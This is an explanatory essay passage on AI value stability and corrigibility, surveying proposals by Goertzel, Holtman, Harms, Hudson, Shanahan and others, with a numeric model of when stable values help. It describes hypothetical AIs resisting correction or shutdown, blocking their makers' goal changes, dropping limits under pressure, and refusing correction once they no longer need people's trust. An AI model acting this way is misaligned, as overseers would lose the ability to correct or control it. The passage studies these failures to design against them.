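Goertzel also expects real systems to combine several metagoals and sometimes to suspend the limits. A system that does badly by its goals for a long time may let them change faster, and one that can't survive or grow within the limits may drop them. As he says, this flexibility resembles that of living creatures, but it removes the protection when the system is under the most pressure. A system that gives up goals because they are hard to satisfy will also tend to drift towards easy ones, like the agent that switched from paperclips to staples. Goertzel claims no guarantee and hopes only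 to make some outcomes more likely than others.

### Correction from outside

Designers who doubt they have chosen the right values could build a mind that lets them change those values later. AI researchers call a mind corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without trying to prevent them. Such a mind doesn't have to keep good values on its own, because people can repair any faults they know about. But Holtman (2019) warns that people might not survive the discovery of a loophole in an AI's goals, so he recommends making the initial goals as safe as possible even when the AI accepts correction.

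Self-modification could also remove the willingness to accept correction. Christiano expects that an AI that wants to stay correctable will help its makers keep it that way. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks staying correctable should be the only thing an AI wants. In his view, recursive self-improvement would distort any other preferences about the world, even good ones, so an AI should defer entirely to its operators and have no opinion about how the world should be. If he is right, this approach depends on the desire to stay correctable surviving every modification.

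An AI might accept correction only because it is unsure what people want. Suppose it loses 1 point for asking them and 100 for guessing wrong. It should ask as long as its chance of being wrong is above 1 per cent. As it learns, its estimate of that chance falls below 1 per cent and it stops asking. This is fine if the estimate is accurate, but if the AI has misunderstood people, it will stop asking while it is still wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Ryan Carey showing that an AI with a mistaken picture of people's values can refuse correction even in a framework designed to make it defer. A comment on *Simplifying Corrigibility*, an online essay, adds that the right goal must be among those the AI considers possible. Otherwise, every goal it considers gives it a reason to resist people who try to install the right one.

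An AI whose goal is correctability itself might resist one correction today to make sure it can accept a hundred later. *Simplifying Corrigibility* proposes, as a compromise, defining corrigibility narrowly as not resisting shutdown. It argues that almost everything else people want from a corrigible AI could arise fairly naturally.

Two commenters on *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, a copy of Yudkowsky's entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, disagree about how much an AI's deference to people can achieve. One argues that designers don't have to choose perfect prior probabilities if the AI will adopt the ones people would endorse after reflection. The other replies that the AI must then predict people's judgements, and its model of them may contain the same fault as its priors. This commenter adds that the AI could behave well throughout training, then fall for an outlandish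 threat before anyone has time to correct it. The first commenter answers that designers will need an AI that defers well about values anyway, so the same methods should work for probabilities. That is reasonable, but it assumes that somebody has already solved the harder problem of getting an AI to defer well about values.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) hypothesizes that an AI could also lose the ability to learn from correction without ever wanting to resist it. Suppose a system halves its response to new feedback so that noise won't mislead it, and later halves it nine more times. Each correction now moves it about a thousandth as far as it originally did. The system still obeys its current instructions and doesn't object to new ones, so its operators may notice nothing until they try to teach it something. A test of its motives would not reveal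 the problem either.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to convert nearly any goal into one that accepts updates. Suppose an AI expects to score 100 on its current goal if it keeps that goal and 40 if its makers change it, and blocking the change would lower its score by 5 points. An ordinary agent blocks the change, because 95 is better than 40. Hudson's agent instead scores each action by the reward it would expect if it could prevent updates without lowering its score. Accepting the change then scores 100 and blocking it scores 95, so the agent accepts. It also maximizes only the current step's score, without planning ahead to raise later ones. The method produced corrigible behaviour in small simulated worlds and in language models given the method in their prompts.

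The transformed goals are safer because they discourage deliberate self-modification, but they don't show whether an agent's acceptance of correction can survive a long series of changes. An accidental change could remove that acceptance. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still describes designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers whether a superintelligent agent might accept correction because people's trust helps it govern well. It may do so while it needs their trust, but if it later became able to manage without them, the same reasoning would lead it to stop accepting correction.

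### Reflection without a self

These proposals all assume that a mind that examines itself keeps a point of view from which to prefer one successor to another. In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, imagines a mind that gives up the usual human point of view. A reflective person may wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything she perceives is an illusion, and conclude that only her own thinking is certain. She then pictures herself as separate from the world and worries whether that self will survive. Shanahan thinks that evolution built this idea of the self into human brains and that an AI could do without it.

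He pictures a society of AIs that regularly split and merge, combining their memories, with enough time in between for connected thought. Such beings would have little use for the question "Will I survive?" He calls an AI post-reflective if it has confronted such questions and no longer asks them. He sees no reason to expect such an AI to want to modify itself or create successors, so recursive self-improvement might stop.

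Shanahan presents this as a possibility, not a prediction. He also says the transition doesn't depend on reaching a particular level of intelligence, so an AI might improve itself many times before losing interest, and other AIs might never make the transition.

An AI that gave up the idea of a separate self might still keep its other goals. Only goals that refer to the self, such as survival or being the one that makes the most paperclips, would lose their point. An AI that just wants more paperclips to exist would still have a reason to build a better paperclip-maker. If it foresaw that a certain kind of reflection would end its interest in paperclips, it might avoid that reflection. Shanahan suggests that an AI capable of suffering might seek the post-reflective condition for relief, but an AI that cares only about paperclips would not have that motive.

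### When stability helps and when it harms

Whether makers should want a mind's values to be stable depends on how good those values are and what would change them. Let p be the chance that the values are right at the start, a the chance that later changes would spoil right values, and b the chance that they would repair wrong ones. Stability makes the mind more likely to end up with the right values if pa > (1 − p)b. In both of these invented cases, the values are probably wrong at the start.

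| What changes the values | p | a | b | Chance they end up right if stable | Chance they end up right if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 10% | 90% | 5% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Criticism and new experience | 10% | 20% | 40% | 10% | 44% |

Random drift is unlikely to fix bad values, because values can be wrong in far more ways than they can be right. Instability is useful only if something makes repairs likely, such as other people who can object. The calculation treats all wrong values as equally bad, but if some would be catastrophic, makers should be warier of change when the present values are only slightly wrong.

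Stability helps most when a mind's values are right and its remaining faults are factual errors, which it will tend to correct as it learns. It does most harm when the values are wrong and the mind protects them from everyone who could correct them. Designers who aren't sure which kind of mind they have built would want its acceptance of correction to be its most stable trait, though they would then depend on the judgement of whoever corrects it.
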